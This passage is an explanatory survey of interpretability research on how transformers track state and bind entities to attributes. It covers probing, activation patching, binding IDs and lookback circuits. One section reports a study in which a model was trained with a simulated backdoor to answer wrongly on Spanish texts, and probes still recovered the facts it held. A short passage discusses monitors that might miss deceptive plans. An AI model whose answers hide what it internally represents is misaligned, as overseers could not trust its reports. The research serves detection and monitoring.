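# How language models track changing state internally: entity binding, program variables and board positions

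## What tracking state means and how it is tested inside a model

State tracking is the task of working out how things stand after a series of changes, given how they stood at the start. Language models, which generate text by predicting it piece by piece, face this task whenever a text reports changes without summing them up. The *state* is how things stand at one point in the sequence: what each box holds, say, or what each variable equals. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write the rule as

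$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $s_{t-1}$ is the old state, $x_t$ is the latest change and $f$ is the update. In words: new state = update(old state, change).

Suppose Box A holds a coin and Box B holds a key. The text then swaps the contents of the two boxes and takes the coin out of Box B. Box A now holds the key and Box B is empty, though no sentence reports either fact. A program poses the same kind of problem:

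```
x = 3
y = x + 2
x = 7
```

At the end, x is 7 and y is 5. The last line does not change y, so recomputing y from the latest x gives the wrong answer, 9. In the chess game 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Ng5, the last entry gives only the square where a knight lands. The reader needs the earlier position to know which knight moved and that it left f3 empty.

Some definitions are stricter. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) defines state tracking as maintaining and updating an internal representation over time, though a model could reach the right answer without doing this. The looser definition, working out the current state by any means, leaves the method to be determined by experiment. Under either definition, long sequences are still hard. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that no pretrained model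 it tested, including closed frontier models, robustly solved even the "soluble" problems in its long-sequence benchmark. This class excludes harder problems such as following the order of five shuffled objects.

### Binding, updating and retrieving

Giving the right answer about Box A requires binding, updating and retrieving. Binding means representing that two items in the text belong together, such as the coin and Box A. Updating means accounting for a change to those pairs. Retrieving means producing the right item when a question or the next word calls for it. If a model answers "coin" after a swap has put the key in Box A, it may have bound the items correctly but failed to account for the swap, or it may have accounted for the swap but retrieved the wrong item.

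Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that earlier natural-language studies of the mechanisms of pretrained models mostly used texts in which nothing changes. For example, a text states that the apple is in Box 1, and some sentences later the model has to complete "Box 1 contains the". Success on this task is evidence about binding and retrieval, but it provides almost no evidence about updating.

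### What a transformer has to work with

The models in these experiments are nearly all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer reads the vector at a token position, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, one layer does this:

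$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream after the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the same stream after attention has added its output. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a "query" at the current token, compares it with "keys" at the tokens so far, and copies in an average of those tokens' "values", weighted by how well each key matches the query.

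At each token, the model can attend only to that token and earlier ones. By the time it processes "swap the contents", it has already computed the vectors at the first mention of Box A, and later text can't change them. If the model represents the new contents of Box A anywhere, it has to do so at a later token.

The other feature is that every token passes through the same fixed number of layers, however hard the text is at that point. Attention in layer 11 reads the output of layer 10 at earlier tokens. So if the state after the fourth change is complete only at layer 10, the state after the fifth can't be ready before layer 11. Mozer and colleagues argue that a state updated this way moves to a higher layer with each change until no layers are left. There are ways around this limit. Some series of changes can be computed in a single step. For example, a model can work out how many coins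 a box holds by adding up all the deposits at once, without computing each intermediate total. A model can also write the state out as text, which brings it back in at the bottom layer.

A transformer therefore has two broad options. It can keep a *running state*, which it revises as it reads each change, or it can assemble an answer from the original facts and the reported changes only when it reaches the question. A running state lets the model answer any question. Under the second option, the model works out only what the question asks and may never represent the contents of the other boxes. This option suits the architecture rather well, since attention can still reach every earlier token.

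Correct answers do not show which option a model uses. In the coin and key example, both options give "key" after the swap, but so does the shortcut "name the object that did not start in this box", which involves no tracking. The same problem arises in trained models. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to report the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. Each model learned one of two mechanisms, and runs that differed only in the order of the training data sometimes learned different ones. Both kinds of model were accurate up to roughly the length they had trained on, so a test set of ordinary length would not have distinguished them. On longer sequences, one mechanism tended to be more accurate than the other.

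### Reading activations with a probe

To find out which method a model uses, researchers examine its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact from those numbers. A *linear probe* uses only a weighted sum of them, so it has little capacity to compute the fact itself.

Take a text in which Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text swaps the contents of Box R and Box S, then asks what Box R holds. The answer is the sock. A probing experiment on texts of this kind goes as follows:

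1. Generate many such texts with different objects, boxes and swaps, so that the true state of each is known.
2. Run the model on them and save the residual stream at one token position and one layer, for instance at the last token before the answer.
3. Label each saved vector with the fact of interest, such as which box now holds the sock.
4. Train the probe to predict the label from the vector.
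5. Measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen, then repeat for the other layers.

What a probing experiment can show depends on the labels the probe is trained to predict. Tang and colleagues chose labels that distinguish a running state from an answer assembled on demand. They tested CodeLlama-13B on an existing benchmark of box puzzles with seven boxes and 100 possible objects. "Global" probes predicted which box held a given object, whichever box the question was about. "Local" probes predicted only whether the object was in the box that the question named. Both read the model's activations at the last token before the answer. On objects that the text had mentioned, the global probes stayed below 0.3 accuracy, against about 0.12 for guessing, while the local probes came close to 0.9, against 0.5 for guessing. The global probes should have done better if the model kept a running state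 of all seven boxes, so the result favours an answer assembled on demand.

A failed probe is weak evidence that the state is absent. The model might encode the state in a form that a weighted sum cannot read, or spread it over several tokens. Tang and colleagues tried other positions, including the full stop after the last change, but none gave better results.

Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with small pre-transformer sentence encoders, which they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with roughly 80 percent accuracy, about as well as from encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of that information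 came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. Researchers also check that a probe isn't just learning the task itself by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels, which should do much worse.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, study a case closer to state tracking. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the state includes the depth (how many brackets are open) and which bracket must close next. Their probes could read the depth, but deleting the directions that the depth probe relied on did not reduce accuracy at all on the harder versions of the task. Preventing each closing bracket from attending to its matching opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random connection.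 The model still appears to use the depth signal, since further interventions on the queries and keys indicated that depth and distance help determine where it attends.

### Testing use by patching

*Patching* replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another run and checks whether the output changes. With the rabbit, the sock and the toy, it takes two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on the original text, whose answer is "sock", and save its activations.
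2. Run it on a text that is identical except that Box S starts with a cup. The answer is now "cup".
3. Run the cup text again, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the residual stream with the vector saved from the sock text.
4. See whether the answer moves from "cup" towards "sock". Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

Li and colleagues score the movement on a scale where 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the original preference. Let LD be the log-probability of "sock" minus that of "cup". Then

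$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{cup text}}}{LD_{\text{sock text}} - LD_{\text{cup text}}}$$

If LD is 4 on the sock text, −4 on the cup text and 2 after the patch, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. A high score means that the patched vector carried information the output depends on, and a probe cannot establish that dependence.

The patch, though, detects only the difference between the two prompts. Both texts contain the same swap, so the sock-and-cup pair can show where information about the object's identity moves through the model, but not which mechanism handles the swap. To study the swap, the experimenter needs two prompts with the same objects but different exchanges of boxes. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the second prompt "essentially defines the task".

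Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, built separate pairs for the object, for the box in the question and for the box it swaps with, and ran 300 examples of each on Gemma-2-9B. They found that the identity of the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer, in the later layers. If the model had rebuilt the whole state at the swap, the identity should have passed through an updated representation of Box R. Information about the boxes, by contrast, took effect mainly after the swap sentence, and patching had more effect at the last token before the answer than at the full stop that ends the swap. The model seems to keep a compact record of which boxes changed places and apply it when the question comes.

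So a probing study and a patching study, on different models, both suggest that models assemble the answer only when asked for it. However, both studies used box puzzles in plain English, where the text names the objects and the model can retrieve them from earlier in the text. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why they saw no step-by-step updating. The result may not apply to tasks where the current state never appears in the text, such as tracking board positions in models trained on Othello moves.

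*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes several ways that patching results can mislead. Copying an activation from the sock run into the cup run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore "sock", while copying from the cup run into the sock run tests whether the original activation is *necessary* for "sock". The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, corrupting just one leaves the output intact, so both look unimportant. If both heads are needed, restoring just one has no effect. Some models also have backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual one, though they tend to compensate only partially. A patch can also put the model in a condition that no real text would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this among the main risks, along with conclusions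 that hold only for a narrow set of prompts.

Probing and patching work best together. Once a probe has found the directions that seem to encode a fact, an experimenter can patch only those directions in the vector. If the output changes to match, the model uses the information the probe reads. The output does not always change. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences generated by a process with hidden states and probed for the best possible estimate of the current state. In OLMo-2-1B, a linear probe recovered that estimate well, but patching had no effect on the output, even when the experimenters replaced the entire residual stream at the site they tested.

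## How a model marks which attribute belongs to which entity

To work out the effect of a swap or a removal, a model first has to represent which attribute belonged to which entity at the start. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Asked which city Bob lives in, a model should answer "Bangkok". It can recall from its weights that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but the pairing of Bob with Thailand exists only in this text. The activations therefore have to carry the pairings as well as the words Alice, Bob, France and Thailand, because the same four words would fit a text in which Alice lives in Bangkok.

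### The binding ID mechanism

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem with *binding IDs*, abstract labels that mark two items as a pair. They call the people *entities* and the countries *attributes*. The mechanism has four steps:

1. The model gives each pair an ID that doesn't depend on what the pair contains. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1.
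2. The activations at each name encode both the name and its ID, so those at "Bob" encode Bob and ID 1.
3. The activations at each country encode both the country and its ID, so those at "Thailand" encode Thailand and ID 1.
4. When a question names Bob, the model retrieves the attribute with the same ID as Bob, which is Thailand.

A simple way to store two pieces of information in one vector is to add two vectors together. Feng and Steinhardt hypothesised that models do exactly this:

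$$\text{entity vector} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{attribute vector} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the entity, $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ represent ID number $k$. The vector for ID 0 on a name can differ from the vector for ID 0 on a country, as long as the model can match the two.

They tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, starting with two predictions that do not depend on the additive form. One, *factorizability*, is that the activations at a country's token hold all the information the model needs about that country and its ID. They ran the model on a second text with other names and countries, then patched the activations at its first country into the original text, replacing those at the first country there. If the second text begins with someone in Italy, the model should now place Alice in Rome and leave Bob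 in Bangkok. The results matched this prediction. When they also patched in the first name, the model linked the new name to the new country, but when asked about Alice it gave the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

The other prediction is *position independence*. If the model matches IDs, the apparent position of each activation in the text should not matter. LLaMA models apply position information inside each attention layer, so an experimenter can change an activation's apparent position without altering the activation. Swapping the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. Swapping those of the two countries had a small effect, with the country that appeared later becoming somewhat more likely as an answer, whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias unrelated to binding and correct for it by subtracting the typical log-probability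 of the first and second countries before scoring the answers.

All these experiments held the activations at the other context tokens fixed after each patch. They therefore test how the model stores entity-attribute pairs once it has processed the text, but not how it computes the IDs.

### Swapping the IDs

The additive formulas suggest a more direct test, which is to change the IDs and leave the names and countries alone. An experimenter can't observe $b_A(0)$ or $b_A(1)$ separately, but the difference between them is enough. Feng and Steinhardt estimated it from 500 sampled texts. Since any country can come first or second, the country vectors cancel out when one average is subtracted from the other:

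$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \text{mean(second attribute)} - \text{mean(first attribute)}$$

Adding $\Delta_A$ to the activations at "France" changes its ID from 0 to 1. Subtracting $\Delta_A$ at "Thailand" changes its ID from 1 to 0. Alice still has ID 0, which now matches Thailand, so the model should answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob. A similar difference $\Delta_E$ swaps the IDs on the names. If the experimenter swaps the IDs on both the names and the countries, Alice and France both have ID 1, and the original answers should return.

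The accuracies below count an answer as correct if it fits the original text:

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap IDs on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap IDs on the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap IDs on both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

A model that had lost track of the pairs would score about 0.5. Scores near zero mean the model consistently gave the other person's city, as the theory predicts. The recovery after a double swap is also hard to explain if the interventions were only damaging the representation.

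The model can also use the altered pairs in further inference. In a harder task, the question added facts such as "the person living in Paris likes tan" and asked for Alice's favourite colour. LLaMA-65B's accuracy was 0.73 for one person and 0.79 for the other. Swapping only one side of the pairs reduced accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.28, and swapping both sides restored it to 0.71 and 0.77. The method also worked when each statement linked three items, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts".

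### A continuous space of IDs, and an exception

Feng and Steinhardt argue that binding IDs in LLaMA-13B form a continuous subspace, rather than a fixed list with one vector for the first pair, another for the second and so on. On this account, any two points in the subspace can serve as IDs if they are far enough apart, but random vectors outside it cannot. In their experiment, they first removed the difference between two pairs' IDs, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave each pair a new vector, made by mixing the differences they had measured between the first, second and third IDs in three-pair texts. Accuracy recovered for most mixtures, including those with negative weights, as long as the two new vectors were far enough apart. When the vectors were close together, the model confused the pairs.

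The IDs also transfer between tasks to some extent. With three pairs in the text, the experimenters erased the IDs in the capitals task and inserted differences measured on that task or on others. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own differences, 0.80 with those from a task about favourite foods and 0.71 with those from one about coloured shapes. Random vectors gave 0.31, about chance. Differences from texts that stated all the names before all the countries ("Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively") gave 0.87, so the IDs do not simply mark which words share a sentence. Differences from longer biographies gave only 0.47.

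Interventions of this kind worked in every sufficiently large model that Feng and Steinhardt tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and worked better in larger models. But they found that Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model further trained on instructions, solved one task differently. The task was to classify a film review, with the options listed before the review. In one text, C stood for "Negative" and A for "Positive", and a second text swapped the letters. Patching activations from one text into the other changed nearly all the answers, even when only the end of each option word and the whitespace after it were patched. If the model had used binding IDs, this would have changed nothing, because the activations at "Negative" would encode that word and the ID of the first option, which are the same in both texts. The activations at each option must therefore have contained the letter itself, which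 Feng and Steinhardt call *direct binding*.

### Is a binding ID just an order number?

In every task where Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs, the first entity belonged with the first attribute and the second with the second. "ID 0" might therefore mean "these belong together" or only "first of its kind". The position test doesn't distinguish between these meanings, because moving an activation preserves any order signal already in it.

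Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a signal, which they call an *ordering ID*. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes. One starts with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ends with "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box letter in the last phrase of 1,000 texts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the boxes' positions along one direction followed the order in which the text had introduced them.

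They then shifted the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The model's answer changed from "coffee" to "stone" after one step and to "map" after two. In this text, a third step still gave "map", and the model never output the fourth object, "coat". Across many texts, however, the fourth object was the most common answer after three steps. Dai and colleagues report similar results for Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama model fine-tuned on code.

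Dai and colleagues tested whether the direction encodes a box's order or how many tokens into the text it appears, since the two usually rise together. They put filler phrases of varying length at the start, which shifts every token but leaves the order unchanged. The signal correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the amount of filler. It also persisted when they repeated an earlier sentence so that the second and third boxes fell at the same token position in different texts.

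Dai and colleagues also tested texts that don't place any object in a box, with phrases like "the stone is here and Box M is there". The order signals of the first object and the first box still matched almost as closely as when the text connected them, so the direction in the model's activations that carries these signals mainly encodes order. When a text lists objects and their boxes in the same order, a model can bind them correctly by matching order alone. Order can also help when the counts differ. In texts that put several objects in one box, objects still tended to lie closer along this direction to their own box than to arbitrary ones. However, Dai and colleagues took their activations from the question, so their results don't explain how the signal gets into the context.

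A single number per entity is not enough when one entity has several attributes of the same type, as in "Jose was born in Austin and is now living in Berlin". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B use something like a grid, in which one direction encodes which entity an attribute belongs to and another encodes which relation links them. If Jose is the second person and current residence is the second relation, "Berlin" is in cell (2, 2). When the experimenters moved the activation of "Berlin" around the plane formed by these two directions, the model was most likely to retrieve "Berlin" when the activation was near the centre of its cell, and less likely further out. Disturbing the activations within the plane reduced accuracy sharply, while equivalent changes in random directions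 had little effect.

The grid reflects meaning as well as order, since relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", had similar positions in it. The overall arrangement stayed much the same when the text stated the later people's attributes in a different order from the first person's, so the relation number seems to reflect the order in which the text first introduced the relations.

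These results also complicate the idea that the model reserves a single subspace for binding. A projection that recovered the grid from texts about one subject often did worse on texts about another. It did better once Dai and colleagues corrected for the shift between the two subjects, but they used the known answers to estimate a separate correction for each cell, so some improvement was likely in any case. A shift that is about the same for every cell would be consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's transfer results, because they transferred only the differences between IDs, and subtracting one ID from another cancels a common shift.

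A model can use several cues to find the right item, including an order number, the word itself and a stored pointer.

### Reading bound facts out of activations

If activations contain both the items and their IDs, we should be able to reconstruct the facts a text states without querying the model. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces a tool that does this for Tulu-2-13B, called a *propositional probe*. Each text in the study gives a name, country, occupation and favourite food for each of two people. The probe has two parts and returns statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

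The first part finds the items using four linear probes, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods, which read the activations at layer 20 of 40. At each token, each probe returns the closest value on its list, or nothing if no value is close enough. In these texts, a country is always where someone lives, so identifying the country also identifies the relation.

The second part pairs them up. Feng and colleagues looked for the directions that carry binding by computing a matrix of second derivatives, which measures how small changes on the entity side and the attribute side jointly affect binding. They kept the 50 most important directions out of 5,120 and scored the match between two tokens as

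$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the tokens' layer-15 activations, $U$ contains the 50 directions and $S$ weights them by importance. For every country, occupation or food it finds, the tool chooses the name with the highest score. Swapping this 50-dimensional part of the activations between two names also swapped the model's answers, even in texts with three people, although the experimenters had computed the directions from texts with only two.

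They fitted the probe on simple English templates and tested it on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the probe with asking the model about each fact in turn. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the share of texts for which the method returned exactly the six true facts. The second is the average overlap between the true and returned sets, which is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

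| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| English templates | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| English stories | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 / 0.78 | 0.26 / 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 / 0.49 | 0.98 / 0.99 |
| English stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 / 0.51 | 0.24 / 0.76 |
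| Spanish stories, after backdoor training | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.68 |

On ordinary texts, the probe did no better than asking the model directly. Some of its errors came from failing to recognise words. For example, the food probe identified the right foods in only 58 percent of the Spanish stories. But the pairing step does matter, because replacing the binding directions with 50 random directions reduced the overlap on the simple templates from 0.99 to 0.33.

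The lower rows of the table show two cases in which the model represented many of the facts correctly but answered otherwise. When Feng and colleagues put "Always answer the opposite" before the text, the model's answers became unreliable, but the probe's output barely changed. They also trained a copy of the model to give wrong answers whenever the text was in Spanish, to simulate a hidden backdoor. Its answers to Spanish texts were then always wrong, but the probe still achieved an overlap of 0.68. The backdoor result is only partial, because the probe recovered the full set of facts for 9 percent of texts, compared with 26 percent before the training.

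In a third test, texts stated the genders of two people in jobs with gender stereotypes, for instance that the CEO is female and the nurse male. The model answered less accurately when the text went against the stereotype. The probe showed the same bias to a smaller degree, so the stereotype seems to affect the pairing as well as the answer. Dai and colleagues (2026) applied the grid described above to this set-up and identified the right person with an accuracy of 0.95 for stereotypical texts and 0.94 for the others, higher than the averages Feng and colleagues had reported.

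These probes are still far from a practical monitor. The lists contained between 14 and 60 values each, and nothing in the texts changed over time. With three people in the text, the matching score did not clearly separate the second from the third. A monitor's results also depend on which part of the activations it reads. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) studied a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into vocabulary words. Others have proposed reading this part to see what a model is about to do. The paper tested Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT on sentences in which one person acts on another, such as a doctor treating someone. Linear probes on the full residual stream identified who did what almost perfectly. On the translatable part alone, they did worse than on a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that reads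 only this part could detect "model", "user" and "deceive" but miss which of the two plans to deceive the other. However, removing the most active directions in that part had a specific damaging effect on binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT, though not in the other two models.

### Why training produces binding IDs

Nobody designs binding IDs into a model, and their origin is hard to study in pretrained models because an experimenter can't easily vary the training. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a minimal binding task. Each input has two entity-attribute pairs and a query, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and the right output is "tall". The actual data uses arbitrary tokens in new combinations, so a network can't learn in advance which attribute goes with which entity.

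To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the final token over many inputs that asked about the first pair, and did the same for the second. Then, on inputs with entities not used to compute the averages, they subtracted one average and added the other. They measured how often the network switched to the other pair's attribute, which they call the *flip rate*. A transformer with the dimensions of GPT-2 Small reached a flip rate of 100 percent, so the information about which pair the query belongs to did not depend on the particular words.

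A patching experiment located the source of this information. The inputs "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" both have the answer "friendly", but Alice is in the first pair of the first input and the second pair of the second. If an attention head encodes "first pair", copying its output from the first input into the second should make the network answer "tall". Two heads in the first layer produced most of this effect. Their outputs were similar across inputs that asked about the same pair position, whatever the words. Retrieving the attribute involved many more heads, spread over later layers.

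Li and Webb then varied the training data. The flip rate was 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100 percent with every larger vocabulary they tried. Five tokens allow only a few hundred different inputs, which a network could memorise. They also restricted some tokens to a single role in training, either entity or attribute. As the share of restricted tokens rose from zero to all, the flip rate fell from 100 to 44 percent. The reason for this fall is less obvious, because even when each token's role is fixed, the network still has to infer the pairs from the input.

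Restricting roles had a stronger effect in Li and Webb's other task, where networks saw an example of a pattern such as ABA or ABB and completed a new sequence with the same pattern. The roles were the positions A and B. When each token could appear in only one role, the flip rate for a corresponding intervention fell to nearly zero, although accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed close to perfect. A network could answer correctly in this task by learning which tokens usually fill which role. With small vocabularies, networks reached high accuracy first and developed the word-independent mechanism only after much more training.

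Li and Webb also replaced the transformer with a multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, and its flip rate on the binding task was again 100 percent. They conclude that these mechanisms develop mainly because of diverse data rather than the transformer's design.

Li and Webb's evidence supports a narrower claim about binding, because their intervention changes the signal at the query, whereas Feng and Steinhardt changed the IDs on the names and countries themselves. Li and Webb also define their "ID" by whether the query matches the first or the second pair, so it could equally be an ordering ID. The perceptron does not keep separate activations for each token, so the intervention alters the state of the whole network, and how the perceptron implements the mechanism remains unknown. The perceptron also receives every token in a fixed input slot, with the two pairs always in the same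 places. The result may not carry over to longer texts, where a pair can appear anywhere and the model has to find it.

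## How a model finds the bound item when asked

Suppose a text says that the apple is in Box F and the computer is in Box Q, then continues "Box F contains the". The model has to get from the label F to the word "apple". The activations at "apple" can't contain the label, because "Box F" comes after "apple" in the text and later words cannot change earlier activations. The model needs some other link, such as the order in which the text lists things.

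### A circuit with four groups of attention heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced this link in LLaMA-7B. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes and never move anything. They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another, and worked backwards from the output. They first found the attention heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then the heads that feed those, and so on. The result was a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. In the order in which information flows, they are:

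1. *Structure Readers* (5 heads) work at the first mention of Box F. They attend mostly to words in the same clause.
2. *Position Detectors* (20 heads) work at the second mention of Box F, in the question. They pick up what the model stored at the first mention, including where the clause comes in the list.
3. *Position Transmitters* (7 heads) copy that position to the last token, "the".
4. *Value Fetchers* (40 heads) also work at the last token. They use the position to attend to the right object and copy "apple" to the output.

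Patching between texts with different objects and boxes provides the evidence that the middle groups carry a position. Suppose the second text asks about its third box. If a head carries the object's identity, patching its output into the first text should make the model name the second text's object. If it carries a position, the model should name the first text's third object. An automated search found that 14 of the 20 Position Detectors and 5 of the 7 Position Transmitters carry position, while all 40 Value Fetchers carry the object.

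When Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 72-head circuit with its average, the circuit still reached 66 percent accuracy, the same as the whole model. Random sets of 72 heads scored zero. The model also has other ways to get the answer. Without the Position Transmitters, the circuit alone fell to 2 percent, but the whole model still reached 23 percent, perhaps because backup heads took over.

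The Structure Readers are the least understood group. Removing them lowered the whole model's accuracy only from 66 to 58 percent, and the patching tests did not show what information they carry, so their name is based only on their attention pattern.

A head's attention pattern is a risky basis for deciding that the model relies on that head. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found this in three models with about a billion active parameters each. In one task, the text says where two people live and then asks about one of them. Xu removed the five heads in each model that looked most relevant because they attended strongly from the last word to the correct city. For comparison, Xu also removed random heads from the same layers, and heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

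| Model | Accuracy before | Heads that attend to the correct city | Heads that attend to the preceding token | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49% | +37 | −6 | −8 |
| OLMo 1B | 79% | −27 | −32 | +6 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91% | −9 | −38 | about −6 |

In Pythia, the heads that seemed to find the answer were interfering with the task. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of any text and only secondarily to the city. Excluding heads of this type gave a better selection in Pythia, where removing the new top five lowered performance by 16 points. In OLMo, the same filter excluded the heads that mattered. Xu therefore recommends removing heads one at a time to test what each one does. This warning applies less to the rest of the LLaMA-7B circuit, because Prakash and colleagues chose those heads by their effect on the output.

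#### What fine-tuning changed

Prakash and colleagues also examined three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. Vicuna-7B, trained on conversations, scored 67 percent on the box task, about the same as the original. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both trained on arithmetic, scored 82 percent, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to the task.

The original circuit of 72 heads was still present in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B. On its own, it reached 73 percent accuracy in Goat-7B and 72 percent in FLoat-7B, better than the whole of LLaMA-7B. A new search in Goat-7B found a larger circuit of 175 heads, which included 54 of the original 72 in the same roles.

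To find out which step had improved, the experimenters ran the same text through both models and patched head outputs from the fine-tuned model into LLaMA-7B. Patching the Value Fetchers raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level, but these heads output the answer, so the patch may simply have copied it over. Patching the Position Transmitters also improved accuracy substantially. This is better evidence that the fine-tuned model has a stronger position signal, because LLaMA-7B's own heads still had to fetch the object.

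### Lookbacks: addresses and pointers

In the box circuit, the model stores information at one token and later uses a reference to find it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found this pattern repeatedly in larger models and named it a *lookback*. It has four parts:

- The *source reference* identifies something, for example as the first character in a story. The model copies it to two places.
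- The *address* is the copy at an earlier token.
- The *payload* is the information stored beside the address.
- The *pointer* is the copy at a later token, where the model needs the payload.

The pointer becomes part of an attention query, and the address becomes part of a key. When the two match, attention copies the payload to the later token. This arrangement is useful when the story comes before the question, because the model can leave labelled information at many tokens and retrieve only what the question requires.

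#### A story about two characters

In one test story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither knows what the other has done. The model is instructed to answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. Carla believes the cup contains coffee, but Bob has no belief about it, so the correct answer for him is "unknown".

Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B-Instruct appears to work as follows:

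1. It gives each item an ordering ID. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and the cup as an address. The payload is the ID "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and their IDs travel to the last token as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the last token receives "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
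5. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at "coffee", and the last token receives the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second container. It matches neither drink, and the correct answer is "unknown".

The model retrieves "second drink" before it retrieves "coffee", even though both are at the same token. Prakash and colleagues tested this with a second story that introduces Carla and her cup first and uses new drinks, so that the answer to the same question is "tea". They patched the last token's activations from this story into the original. Patching after layer 56 of the model's 80 layers changed the output to "tea", as expected if the last token already held the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is not the answer to either story.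 The patched activations must have carried something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story.

Another experiment replaced the activations at the names of the two drinks with those from a story in which the same two sentences came in reverse order. This changed the order information but not the words. The model then named the other drink, most reliably when the replacement was in layers 33 to 38.

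A third experiment changed the source references by replacing the activations at the characters and containers with those from a story that introduced them in the opposite order. This alone had little effect on the answer, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. When the experimenters also held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model gave the wrong drink. The idea that the model simply carries words forward would not predict this difference.

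#### When one character can see the other

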